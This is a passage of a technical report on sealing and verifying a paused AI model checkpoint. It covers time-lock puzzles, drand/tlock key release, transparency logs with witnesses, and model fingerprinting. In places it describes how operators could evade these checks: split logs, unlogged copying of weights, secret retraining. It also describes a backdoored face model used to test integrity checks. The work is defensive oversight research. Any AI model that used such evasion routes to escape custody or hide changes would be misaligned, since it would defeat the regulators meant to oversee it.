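Rivest and colleagues wanted a puzzle in which each step of the calculation needs the result of the step before. They rejected the more obvious method of encrypting a message with a short key and throwing the key away, so that a solver has to search through the possible keys. A thousand computers could divide the keys among themselves and finish a thousand times sooner, and a lucky solver might find the key almost at once.

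Their answer was repeated squaring. The puzzle's creator multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get a number n, and chooses a number of steps, t. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after division by n, squares that, and so on t times. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so the final result is:

2^(2^t) mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. In a toy version, p is 11, q is 23, n is 253 and t is 10. The solver gets these ten numbers in turn:

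4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71

In a small version of Rivest's puzzle, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 253. The third result is 3 because 16 squared is 256, which is 3 more than 253. The tenth result, 71, hides the key. If the key is 100, the creator publishes 171, and the solver subtracts 71 to recover it. Nobody knows a practical way to find the sixth result without first finding the fifth, so a second computer hardly helps, although a faster one does.

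The creator can take a shortcut because it knows p and q. It calculates (p − 1) × (q − 1), which is 10 × 22 = 220. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat after 220 steps, so the creator can replace the exponent 2^10, or 1,024, with its remainder after division by 220, which is 144. The number 2^144 also leaves a remainder of 71.

This saves little work in the toy version, but the reduced exponent stays below 220 no matter how large t is. If t were a million, the solver would need a million squarings, while the creator would need a few dozen multiplications. For an n of 2,048 bits, the creator needs a few thousand multiplications, even if the solver needs trillions.

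An outsider who factored n into p and q could use the same shortcut. Nobody can factor n in practice when the primes are large enough, though a large quantum computer could. Rivest and colleagues knew of no other shortcut, but they did not prove that none exists.

### The LCS35 puzzle

Ron Rivest set a puzzle of this kind in April 1999, when MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary. The laboratory filled a time capsule and agreed to open it when someone solved the puzzle, which Rivest intended to take 35 years.

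To make the puzzle take 35 years, Rivest had to guess how fast computers would become. According to a transcript of his 2019 talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he estimated that a computer could do 3,000 squarings per second in 1999. He expected that speed to grow by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year after that, so he made the puzzle require about 80 trillion squarings. At the 1999 speed, they would have taken about 850 years, so the 35-year estimate depended mostly on his forecast.

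Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that he used an Intel Core i7-6700, an ordinary PC processor, and GMP, a free arithmetic library. A team called Cryptophage finished on 10 May. It used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange for one task, and a new squaring method by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabancı University.

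The sources disagree slightly about Fabrot's running time. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives three years and three months, while MIT CSAIL gives three and a half years. Using Rivest's figure, the speeds work out roughly as follows:

| Machine | Squarings per second | Time for 80 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 | 850 years |
| Fabrot's PC | 780,000 | 3 years 3 months |
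| Cryptophage's FPGA | 15 million | 2 months |

Rivest said he was right to within a factor of two, since the puzzle lasted 20 years instead of 35. This is generous to his forecast, because Fabrot began only around the start of 2016, when his PC was about 15 times as fast as Rivest had predicted for that year. The FPGA was faster still. Rivest said that the basic task of doing 80 trillion squarings "remains unbroken", but that each squaring had become much faster than he predicted.

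He then set a harder puzzle, CSAIL2019. According to ScienceBlogs (2019), it requires 2^56 squarings, about 900 times as many as the 1999 puzzle, and uses a 3,072-bit n. At Cryptophage's speed this would take about 150 years, but MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* says only that it should take at least 15.

### A puzzle for a pause of 547 days

The hypothetical operator wants its checkpoint to stay locked from 1 January 2027 to 1 July 2028. A puzzle timed for a PC like Fabrot's would need about 37 trillion squarings, and someone with Cryptophage's FPGA would finish it in 28 days. A puzzle timed for the FPGA would need about 720 trillion, and the PC would take 29 years to solve it. These figures don't account for faster machines built since 2019.

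Someone also has to start a computer on 1 January 2027 and keep it running until it solves the puzzle. Starting a year late delays the solution by a year. Rivest and colleagues therefore thought puzzles best suited to delays of less than a month, and recommended agents when the release date has to be precise.

Whoever makes the puzzle, whether the operator or an auditor, could secretly keep the primes p and q and use them to open it almost immediately. Nobody could detect this from the published numbers. A trusted execution environment could instead generate the primes and erase them after use, if the verifier trusts it.

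Still, a puzzle depends on no organisation surviving until the release date, which is an advantage over any arrangement with agents.

### How drand releases a key on schedule

In one agent scheme that Rivest and colleagues proposed, each agent publishes a list of public keys, one for each future day, and releases the matching private key when that day comes. A list covering fifty years would take about 3.6 MB. The drand network needs only one public key for all future dates.

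drand is open-source software for producing public random numbers, and a group of organisations called the League of Entropy runs it. Their computers, called nodes, hold shares of a secret signing key. The nodes created the shares together, so that no machine ever held the whole key. At fixed intervals, each node uses its share to sign the number of the current round. Once enough nodes have done so, anyone can combine their partial signatures into one full signature, which the network publishes.

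The arithmetic is much like that for splitting a key among custodians, but the nodes combine signatures and never rebuild the key, because it has to stay secret after each release. The signature for one round opens the content locked to that round but doesn't help open content locked to later rounds.

drand's current network for time-lock encryption is called quicknet. It started on 23 August 2023 and produces a signature of 48 bytes every three seconds. Romailler (2023), in *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*, gives the threshold in October 2023 as 12 of 22 nodes and expected it to rise as members joined. Eighteen organisations ran those nodes at the start, but by July 2026 drand counted 15 members, so the threshold may have changed. drand's *Security Model* requires it to be more than half the nodes.

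On drand's older network, each signature also covered the previous signature, so nobody could know in advance exactly what the nodes would sign. On quicknet, the nodes sign only the round number, so anyone can already lock content to a future round, such as the one for midnight UTC on 1 July 2028, which will be about number 51,073,000.

### How tlock turns a signature into a key

The locking software is called tlock, and Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler explain its mathematics in their paper *tlock*. It uses identity-based encryption, in which a public name, such as an email address, serves as the public key, and a trusted party issues the matching private key. In tlock, the name is the round number, and the nodes issue the private key by signing that number.

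The method needs points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which multiplying is easy and dividing is practically impossible. Anyone who knows a number a and a starting point G can calculate the point aG, but nobody can work back from aG to a. A function called a pairing, written e, takes two points and combines their hidden numbers:

e(aG₁, bG₂) = e(G₁, G₂)^(ab)

Let s be the network's secret key. The network has published the point sG₁. The locking and unlocking then go as follows:

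1. The operator hashes the round number to get a point H, which equals hG₂ for some h that nobody knows.
2. It picks a random number r and calculates e(sG₁, H)^r. It uses a hash of the result to hide the key to the checkpoint.
3. It publishes rG₁ along with the hidden key and destroys r.
4. When the round arrives, the nodes publish their signature, sH.
5. Anyone can now calculate e(rG₁, sH), which is the same value as in step 2, and recover the key.

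Both calculations give e(G₁, G₂)^(rsh). With the toy values r = 3, s = 5 and h = 7, the operator multiplies 5 by 7 and then by 3, while the reader multiplies 3 by the 35 hidden in the signature. Both get an exponent of 105. Before the date, a reader has rG₁, sG₁ and H, but cryptographers know no practical way to compute the shared value from them.

The full scheme adds a step that lets the reader detect a damaged or altered locked key. It also encrypts the large file in the ordinary way and time-locks only the short key, so the time-locking step takes no more work for a 2 TB checkpoint than for a letter. The slowest operation that Gailly and colleagues measured took 38 milliseconds. The nodes do no extra work and don't need to be notified when someone locks data.

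### What could open the lock early

Any 12 of the 22 nodes could together calculate every future signature and open all content locked to quicknet. They could do this privately, and the operator might never find out. To make theft harder, the League regularly replaces the shares without changing the public key, a procedure called resharing. As with the custodians' shares, a thief can't combine old shares with new ones. But 12 members who had all kept their old shares from the same period could still recover the key, so the protection depends on members deleting old shares.

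A software fault made the lock much weaker than this for about eight months. McClurg's *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (2025) explains that version 2, released in June 2024, accepted certain administrative commands from other nodes. A rogue operator could have ordered repeated resharings, approved them in the other members' names and removed those members until only its own nodes were needed, which would have given it the whole key. A League member reported the fault on 18 February 2025, and the developers released a fix the next day.

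McClurg says that nobody used the fault on any major network, because the forced resharings would have been obvious. The inference seems reasonable, though it comes from the team responsible for the software. The team had reviewed every line of the new version and paid for an audit of its cryptography. The fault was in how the program exposed its commands to the network, which shows why counting honest members isn't enough.

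Quantum computers are a more distant threat. According to drand's *Timelock Encryption*, the scheme doesn't resist them, and neither does any widely used replacement. A quantum computer that could break it seems unlikely before July 2028. The risk would be much more serious for a thirty-year lock, since a thief could copy the encrypted weights now and wait for such a machine.

### Locking the checkpoint

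On 1 January 2027 the operator could encrypt the 2 TB checkpoint with a random 32-byte key, lock that key to the round for 1 July 2028, and delete the key and every readable copy of the weights. It would store the encrypted files and the locked key in several places. When the nodes signed the round, anyone with the files could recover the key, decrypt the weights and compare their root with the one recorded before the pause. The signature would also be evidence of the date.

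This would stop the operator from restarting the model early. It would also stop anyone from withholding the key later, including a regulator that changed its mind or an operator that no longer wanted outsiders to see the model. But both benefits depend on the conditions being met. If a readable copy remained on a forgotten server, the operator could run the model in March 2027, and if every encrypted copy were lost, the key would be useless.

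It is hard to check that nobody kept the key and that no readable copies of the weights remain. Attested hardware could create the key, time-lock it and erase it without showing it to the operator, which would prove that nobody kept it. But an auditor still couldn't search every disk for copies of the weights.

An outsider can't tell what is inside the encrypted files. Rivest and colleagues acknowledge that in their agent scheme the locked message "could be junk". The same is true of tlock, so an auditor still has to certify the files before the operator encrypts them.

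The key is released publicly, which may be a problem because anyone who has stolen the encrypted files can read them once the nodes sign the round. Gailly and colleagues point out that a sender can first encrypt the content for one chosen recipient and then time-lock the result. If the recipient were the operator, thieves could not read the weights, but the operator could again refuse to decrypt them. The operator might do better to let the key become public and share the encrypted files only with a custodian.

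A lock also removes choices that the operator or regulator may want later. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it did not know how long the government's order would last. A three-month lock would have kept the model off for weeks after the government withdrew the order, and would have prevented government researchers from testing the new safeguards. If a regulator instead discovered in 2028 that a paused model was more dangerous than anyone had thought, it could not postpone the key's release and would have to secure or destroy every encrypted copy.

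Like a retention proof, an available key obliges nobody to restart the model. A contract or a law would have to do that.

### When the network disappears

drand has already closed one network that people could use for time-lock encryption. It launched fastnet on 1 March 2023 and announced general support for time-lock encryption later that month. Soon afterwards, outside developers found that its signatures did not follow a new technical standard. This was not a security flaw, but the League voted to replace fastnet with quicknet and close the old network.

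Romailler warned in *fastnet to be sunset, long live quicknet* that the members would delete their shares after the closure, which the League then planned for December 2023. Nobody would then be able to open content locked to a date after the closure. He advised users to lock their content again on the new network. The League could not contact users directly, because anyone can use drand without registering.

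If an operator had locked a checkpoint for 547 days on 1 April 2023, the key would have been due in late September 2024, nine months after the planned closure. Following the advice required the key or a readable copy of the weights, and an operator that had locked the model properly would have had neither. drand later gave users until 31 October 2024 to move, so the lock would probably have opened about a month before the deadline.

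A temporary failure would do less harm. If 11 of quicknet's 22 nodes went offline, the other 11 could not produce a signature. Once a twelfth node was back online, the network could still sign the missed round, because the signature depends only on the key and the round number. When the *tlock* paper was written, the League's main network had not missed a round since August 2020.

Permanent closure is harder to plan for. If the members delete their shares of the key, as drand says they would, all content locked to later rounds becomes unreadable until a quantum computer can break the encryption. If they published the whole key instead, anyone could immediately decrypt all of that content, including material meant to stay locked for years.

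Money is the most likely cause of such a closure. McClurg says that funding free public services is tricky and that the team had not managed to pay for rewards for people who report faults. A grant page for the League of Entropy lists maintenance work up to the last quarter of 2026, and the pause in the example begins the day after that quarter ends. However, Filecoin, a large data storage network, depends on drand's random numbers, so its operators have good reason to keep drand running.

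The operator can prepare for drand shutting down by creating a second way to recover the key, such as splitting a copy among five custodians so that any three can reconstruct it. But three dishonest custodians could then open the checkpoint early without drand. Requiring both drand and the custodians to open it would make early opening much harder but permanent loss more likely.

Some invented figures show the size of the trade-off. Suppose drand has a 5% chance of closing before July 2028 and a 2% chance of leaking its key. The custodians have a 0.9% chance of losing too many shares and a 3% chance of colluding. If these events are independent, the results are:

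| Design | Chance of permanent loss | Chance of early opening |
|---|---|---|
| drand alone | 5% | 2% |
| Either drand or the custodians | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| Both drand and the custodians | 5.9% | 0.06% |

As with escrow, the choice depends on whether a leak would be worse than a loss.

A time-lock puzzle could serve as the second path, and it has no custodians who could collude. The operator might set it at 7,200 trillion squarings, which would take Cryptophage's FPGA 15 years. A machine ten times as fast would need about 18 months, so nobody would be likely to solve the puzzle much before July 2028. But if drand closed, the people waiting for the model might not get it until the 2040s. The operator has to choose a second path before it deletes the key on 1 January 2027, because nobody can add one afterwards.

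## Tamper-evident logs disclosed after the restart

Few operators would block all access to a checkpoint for 547 days, because staff may need to test the model, move it to new disks or check that the files are intact. On 1 July 2028 a regulator will want to know what they did. The operator could show its own records, but it could also have rewritten them before the inspection. A transparency log is a public record that its keeper can add to but cannot secretly alter. Such logs have tracked website certificates for over a decade.

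### How website certificates came to need a public log

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that site. Browsers trust many organisations, called certificate authorities, to issue certificates, and a careless or compromised authority can endanger sites that never dealt with it. Someone who holds a false certificate for a site and can intercept a user's traffic can impersonate that site. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that in 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. The break-in led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list certificates as authorities issue them.

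Several independent organisations, including Cloudflare, run these logs. Many browsers reject a certificate unless the site can show that at least two logs have accepted it. Site owners, or services acting for them, watch the logs for certificates the owners did not request. A certificate authority can still issue a false certificate, but it would struggle to use one against those browsers without leaving a public trace.

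On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, issued an advance version of a certificate for google.com without Google's permission. Google's staff found it in the logs (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015, *Improved Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec said it came from internal testing, and later disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the site owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more in a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec audited itself again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for site names that nobody had registered. Without the logs, outsiders would have had little reason to doubt the figure of 23.

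### A custody log with eight records

The hypothetical operator could keep a similar log of everything that happens to its checkpoint. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with hidden tampering in AI models, recommends write-once storage, approval of changes by several people, regular rehashing and a record of every modification. Most of its details concern training data, but the same precautions suit stored weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a "model ledger", a Merkle tree with one entry for each checkpoint. A custody log would need an entry for each event, and a quiet pause might produce eight:

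| Record | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 January 2027 | The operator stores the checkpoint and notes its root |
| 2 | 4 January 2027 | A custodian receives an encrypted copy |
| 3 | 8 March 2027 | Two employees unlock the decryption key |
| 4 | 8 March 2027 | They run the model on 16 GPUs for six hours as a test |
| 5 | 1 July 2027 | An integrity check finds the encrypted files unchanged |
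| 6 | 12 January 2028 | Staff move the encrypted files to new disks |
| 7 | 20 June 2028 | The operator replaces the chat template |
| 8 | 1 July 2028 | The operator unlocks the key and restarts the model |

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, specify how to build such a log for certificates, and note that the method works for any kind of data. The operator builds a Merkle tree from the records, as it did from the blocks of the checkpoint. Before hashing, it puts a different byte in front of a record than in front of a pair of digests, so that nobody can pass off one as the other. The numbers in this diagram show which records each digest covers:

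```
                   root
                /         \
          1–4                 5–8
         /   \               /   \
     1–2       3–4       5–6       7–8
     / \       / \       / \       / \
    1   2     3   4     5   6     7   8
```

The operator then signs the root together with the number of records and the time. This short statement is a signed tree head.

To prove that the test run is in the log, the operator supplies record 4 and an inclusion proof made up of three digests: 3, 1–2 and 5–8. The verifier hashes record 4 and joins the result to digest 3, then to 1–2, then to 5–8. If the outcome matches the signed root, the log contains the record. Each doubling of the log adds one digest to the proof, so a log of a million records needs only 20 digests, or 640 bytes.

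A consistency proof shows that a newer log still contains everything in an older one. Suppose the regulator saved the tree head at the end of March 2027, when the log had four records. Its root is digest 1–4 in the diagram. At the restart, the operator supplies digest 5–8, and the regulator hashes the two digests together. If the result matches the new root, the first four records are unchanged. If the operator had deleted the test run, the left half of its tree would be different, and it could not find a digest that combined with the saved root to produce the new one.

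If the regulator had saved the tree head after six records, it would need three digests, covering records 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. It would combine the first two to rebuild the old root, and all three to rebuild the new one.

Someone outside the company has to save those tree heads. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (2026) describes Brian Kuan's simpler log for AI agents, in which each line includes a hash of the line before. A company that holds the only copy can delete a day of embarrassing records and recompute every later hash, and the file will pass all its checks. To address this, Kuan proposes that an outside party periodically store the number of records and the latest hash.

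### Keeping the records sealed until July 2028

The operator may not want the public to know which custodian has the copy, which machines hold the files or who can unlock the key. During the pause, it can therefore log only a commitment to each record, which is a hash of the record combined with a long random string. Outsiders can see how many entries there are and roughly when each one appeared, but they can't read the records.

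After the restart, the operator gives the regulator the eight records and their random strings. The regulator hashes each pair and compares the result with the log. The operator cannot change the test's recorded length from six hours to two, because the digest would no longer match. If it forgot to log an event in March 2027, it can only add the event at the end of the log, where its position shows that it was added late.

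*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) presents FG-Trac, a system that works in a similar way for training logs. It keeps the raw logs private and publishes a Merkle root on a blockchain. Anyone who later receives a log entry with its proof can check the entry against that root.

The timing of entries can reveal, for example, a burst of activity before an unannounced restart. The operator could hide such patterns by making one entry every day, or 548 in all, counting both the first day and the last. On most days, the entry would state that nobody had used the key or the weights. To conceal a use, the operator would have to commit to a false statement about a particular day, which is harder to excuse than a gap in the log.

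The operator might still refuse or be unable to open a record. The regulator would know the record existed, but not whether the operator had lost it or was hiding it. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, ran into this problem with a log of hashed encryption keys, and advises saving the original before adding its digest to the log. The terms of the pause should probably treat any record the operator cannot open as a failed check. They should also set a date for disclosure, since the operator could otherwise postpone disclosure indefinitely, much as *Safety cases we can check together* suggests for the release of an escrowed model. If some details must stay secret permanently, the operator can commit to them separately and open only the rest.

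Sealing the log prevents anyone outside from spotting a suspicious event until after the restart. The regulator could avoid this delay by receiving the records in confidence as events occur, while the public would still see them only after the restart.

### Two versions of the same log

An operator that runs its own log can keep two versions, showing the regulator one in which record 4 is the test run and everyone else one in which record 4 is another integrity check. Both versions have valid signatures and pass every consistency proof against their own earlier tree heads. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can show different versions of a log to different users. To detect this, the regulator and another reader would have to compare their tree heads. They would find two different roots for a log of the same length, both signed by the operator, which would prove fraud.

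A witness is an outside organisation that routinely receives each new tree head with a consistency proof, checks it against the last one it signed, and adds its signature if the new log extends the old. It has to store only the latest tree head. According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log only grows, but detecting two versions of the log takes several. Witnesses don't examine the records' contents, so they could check a sealed custody log without learning anything about the model.

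If a log has n witnesses and two conflicting versions each carry signatures from k of them, at least 2k − n witnesses must have signed both. Valsorda's keyserver requires signatures from two of three witnesses, so at least one would have to cheat. If only three of ten were required, the operator could show each version to a different group of honest witnesses. Valsorda's solution in that case is to give the people who monitor the log signatures from at least eight of the ten, which must include one of any three. If a regulator required signatures from four of five witnesses for a paused model, at least three would have to cheat.

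An operator could also hide recent events by showing an inspector an old tree head. The witnesses' signatures include the time, so the inspector can reject a tree head whose signatures are more than a day old. Valsorda left this check out of his first version and added it later in about 15 lines of code.

Much of this already exists as free software. Valsorda added a log, privacy protections and witnesses to his keyserver in fewer than 500 lines of code, and collecting the witnesses' signatures delays each update by less than a second. The witnesses are less mature. Transparency.dev counted 15 devices held by trusted custodians, but one team at Google, TrustFabric, was responsible for all of them. According to Transparency.dev, that team is still preparing its production witness.

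### Events that never enter the log

If an employee copies the readable weights to a portable drive during the test in March 2027 and nobody records it, no check on the log itself can reveal the omission. The log stays consistent, the witnesses sign every tree head, and all eight records open correctly in July 2028.

Certificate Transparency avoids much of this problem because a certificate is useful only when a site presents it, and many browsers then require evidence that it was logged. The protection is weaker with software that doesn't require this evidence. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service, without Cloudflare's permission, which Fina attributed to an error during internal testing. Most software that uses this kind of service doesn't require logging, but Fina had logged the certificates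 anyway, and Cloudflare calls their detection lucky for that reason.

Even then, Cloudflare took more than 18 months to notice the first certificate. It sells a service that monitors the logs for customers, but its own alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses.

A stolen copy of the weights runs without anyone's approval, so there is no equivalent of the browser. The regulator could create one by holding the decryption key, as in the attested restart, and releasing it only after receiving an inclusion proof for the request. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a standard for part of this, published by the security company OPAQUE. A key broker releases the key only to hardware that passes attestation, and could log each release. The standard is a developer preview, and its public demonstration uses simulated evidence and a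 placeholder key. It also would not stop anyone from running an unencrypted copy that had already been made.

Other participants will notice some omissions. The custodian knows when it received its copy and can look for record 2, much as Google looked for certificates with its name on them. But nobody outside the company would know to look for a record of an internal test.

Records can also be false from the start. If the test on 8 March actually lasted six weeks, the log would still preserve the recorded figure of six hours. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists as a misconception the idea that putting a model's history on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy.

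### Records outside the operator's control

To find a missing event, the regulator has to compare the log with evidence that the operator could not easily alter. Researchers studying how countries might verify agreements on AI face the same difficulty. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates confirming a party's declared uses of AI chips from ruling out undeclared uses. It proposes six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

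A hardware counter would suit a paused model particularly well. Suppose the key that decrypts the model never leaves a secure device, which counts each use of the key. An inspector reads 212 on the counter on the day of the pause and 215 just after the restart, so the key was used three times. The log lists only two uses, in records 3 and 8, so one is missing. The counter can't show what the missing use was for, and it doesn't count uses of an unencrypted copy of the model.

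Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did. Inspectors check the register, partly by rerunning some of the work, and then assess whether the unexplained chip time would be enough for a violation. This method is better at detecting secret training than secret use. In an invented example, 10,000 chips provide about 131 million chip-hours over 547 days. Retraining the model on 5,000 chips for two months would take 7.2 million chip-hours, or 5.5% of the total, which inspectors might well notice. Running it on 16 chips for a year would take 140,000, or about 0.1%. If the register left 1% of the time unexplained, that would be enough for nine such runs. Baker and colleagues likewise limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for months.

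Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone can identify what chips are doing if a state is trying to disguise it. The task is easier if the operator keeps the paused model on machines that should be switched off, because a meter then only has to detect whether the machines ran.

Door records and cameras might reveal the portable drive, which power meters would miss. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments allowed them in. They mainly want to ensure that declared chips stay in their data centres, but a camera could also cover the room where the weights are. Whistleblowers could also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, though their success depends on the number of accomplices and their continued loyalty. Requiring two employees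 to unlock the key means that at least one other person knows about each use.

Most of the technical methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that the chip features and monitoring devices could be evaded until research advances considerably. If a copy reached a data centre unknown to the regulator, only informants or intelligence agencies would be likely to find it.

### What laboratories publish now

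No AI laboratory appears to publish a log of this kind for the custody of its models. Sigstore's public log is the closest service in use, but it records only that someone signed a model, not what happened to the files afterwards. Some prototypes log what running AI systems do. *Right to History* (2026) applies the design of Certificate Transparency to the actions of AI agents, and *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) does something similar for policy decisions, though without a public service or witnesses.

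Anthropic has released a tool that could work alongside a custody log. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve commits to a model's weights once, which takes about 39 minutes, and can then prove, without revealing the weights, that they produced a particular reply. If the operator put the commitment in record 1, a user in July 2028 could check a reply against the weights of January 2027 without trusting a chip maker.

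Anthropic and its partners tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. The proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 MB and took about 17 seconds to check. Producing proofs required about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, so a regulator would probably ask for proofs of a few dozen test replies and leave everyday use unproved. Anthropic does not promise that the running code exactly matches the protocol the team proved secure.

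## Recognising a model by its fingerprint and its behaviour

Only the operator can produce FlashProve's proofs or open a custody log. A former user in July 2028 may have just an API account and some saved answers, and the restored model has only the text it receives, so both would need another way to recognise the model.

A model fingerprint is a measurement of a model's weights or behaviour that helps identify it. Most fingerprints establish lineage, meaning that one model is the same as another or descends from it. A faithful restart also requires integrity, meaning that the operator made no undeclared changes. If the operator secretly retrains the checkpoint, integrity is lost even though the lineage is unchanged.

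### Fingerprints taken from the weights

Most fingerprinting research is meant to help developers who suspect that someone has copied and renamed their model. A thief would probably alter the copy, so the fingerprint has to survive fine-tuning, pruning (removing weights or whole layers) and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision).

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, compute a fingerprint without running the model. In many language models, every layer has a gate matrix, a grid of weights that controls how much of an intermediate result passes through. A standard calculation splits the matrix into separate directions and gives each a singular value, which measures how strongly the matrix stretches its input in that direction. The method takes the 128 largest values, scales them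 so that they add up to 1, and calculates:

f = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of direction i, and f is roughly the number of directions that matter. Four shares of 0.25 give f = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. The method then averages f within each of eight successive groups of layers, which reduces the model to eight numbers. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their eight numbers, so it runs from 0 to 1.

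In a test on 29 pairs of open models, 9 related pairs scored at least 0.9727 and 14 unrelated pairs scored at most 0.2288. In a larger test with a cut-off of 0.9, the method recognised 27 of 30 related pairs but also matched 4 of 90 unrelated ones.

Stored at four bytes each, the eight numbers take up 32 bytes, the same as a SHA-256 digest, but they can still match after the model's weights change. The open model Qwen2.5-7B scores 1.0000 against both a version that its developer trained further to follow instructions and a version with half the weights pruned. Either change would give a completely different digest.

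A second method compares how models process text. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) run 200 secret texts through a model and record its internal state, a long list of numbers, after every layer. For each text and layer, they calculate how large a change the layer makes relative to the state it receives, how that differs from the layer before, and how far the state has moved from its starting point. They tested 56 models from seven families. Related pairs had an average similarity of 0.887 and unrelated pairs 0.248, and a cut-off of 0.5 classified every pair correctly. At the same cut-off, REEF, an older method that compares the internal states directly, classified all 672 unrelated pairs as related.

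*Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new model's random starting weights already make it favour certain outputs, and that a faint trace of this bias survives training. The paper's test, SeedPrint, feeds random inputs to two models, finds the outputs that both favour, and checks whether these rise and fall together more than they would in unrelated models. It could distinguish small models that had different starting weights but were trained on the same data in the same order. If an operator lost its checkpoint and trained a replacement by the same recipe from new random weights, the replacement might therefore fail this test, though the largest models tested had only seven billion parameters.

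All three methods still find a match after drastic changes:

| Method | Change to the model | Result | Result for unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral fingerprint | Half the weights pruned | 1.0000 | 0.2288 at most |
| Spectral fingerprint | 6 of 32 layers removed | 0.9198 | 0.2288 at most |
| Layer-by-layer changes | Pruned from 7 to 1.3 billion parameters | 0.8840 | 0.248 on average |
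| Layer-by-layer changes | 500 billion tokens of further training | 0.9993 | 0.248 on average |
| SeedPrint | 500 billion tokens of further training | p = 0.002 | p above 0.01 |

Training on the 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) turned Llama 2 into CodeLlama, a model for programming. A match after so much training is a success for a copyright owner, but it gives an inspector at a restart almost no evidence that the model is unchanged. Both the November 2026 checkpoint and a copy that the operator had retrained for a year would match. Tang and colleagues define a related model as one that is identical to the source or derived from it, so their test is not meant to distinguish the two.

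A lower score does not reliably mean a bigger change, so an honest conversion to lower precision can look more suspicious than substantial retraining. In the spectral test, an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.9108 against its original, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had extensive further training on code, scored 0.9727 against the base model.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, try to measure finer differences. They distinguish models with independent origins, models of different sizes from one series, and models that share a base. For models that share a base, they compare the directions in the weight matrices and find differences that depend on the training procedure and the amount of data. This comes closer to a test of integrity, but it requires both sets of weights, and anyone who has both can simply subtract one from the other to see whether they differ.

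Weight fingerprints are most useful in a restart when the digests no longer match and the originals are gone. If the operator says it converted the checkpoint to 8 bits and deleted the 16-bit files, a low fingerprint score would be good reason to doubt that account, while a high score would make it unlikely that the operator had substituted an unrelated model.

### Tests that are meant to fail

An integrity test should react to the smallest change in a model. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) proposes such a test for image classifiers running on someone else's servers. The model's owner prepares a few special images, records the correct labels, and later sends the images to the service. If any returned label differs from the recorded one, the model has been changed.

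Ordinary images are poor at this because a classifier is usually too sure of them. Suppose a model calls a picture a stop sign whenever its score is above zero. A clear photograph scores 5, and an altered model that scores it 4.9 will give the same label. An image that scores 0.05 will change its label after the same alteration. To find images that react in this way, the owner calculates:

s(x) = ‖∂f(W, x)/∂W‖²

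Here f is the model's output for image x, W is its weights, and s measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in W. The owner starts with an ordinary photograph and adjusts its pixels step by step to increase s while keeping the picture recognisable. The owner then selects images that together activate as many of the network's units as possible, because changes near an inactive unit might otherwise go unnoticed.

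One experiment used a face-recognition model with a hidden backdoor, which made it identify anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as a specific actor. One special image detected the change 94.1% of the time, two images 99.8%, and three images every time. In another experiment, an attacker had retrained a traffic-sign model to misread stop signs. Two special images detected this almost always, while two ordinary images detected it 10.6% of the time. Compression from 32 to 8 bits was harder to detect. One image detected it only half the time, but ten detected it in over 99.9% of trials.

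The owner needs the original weights to prepare the images, so an auditor would have to do this work before the pause. The test also can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. This matters less at a restart, where the operator has to declare both kinds of change.

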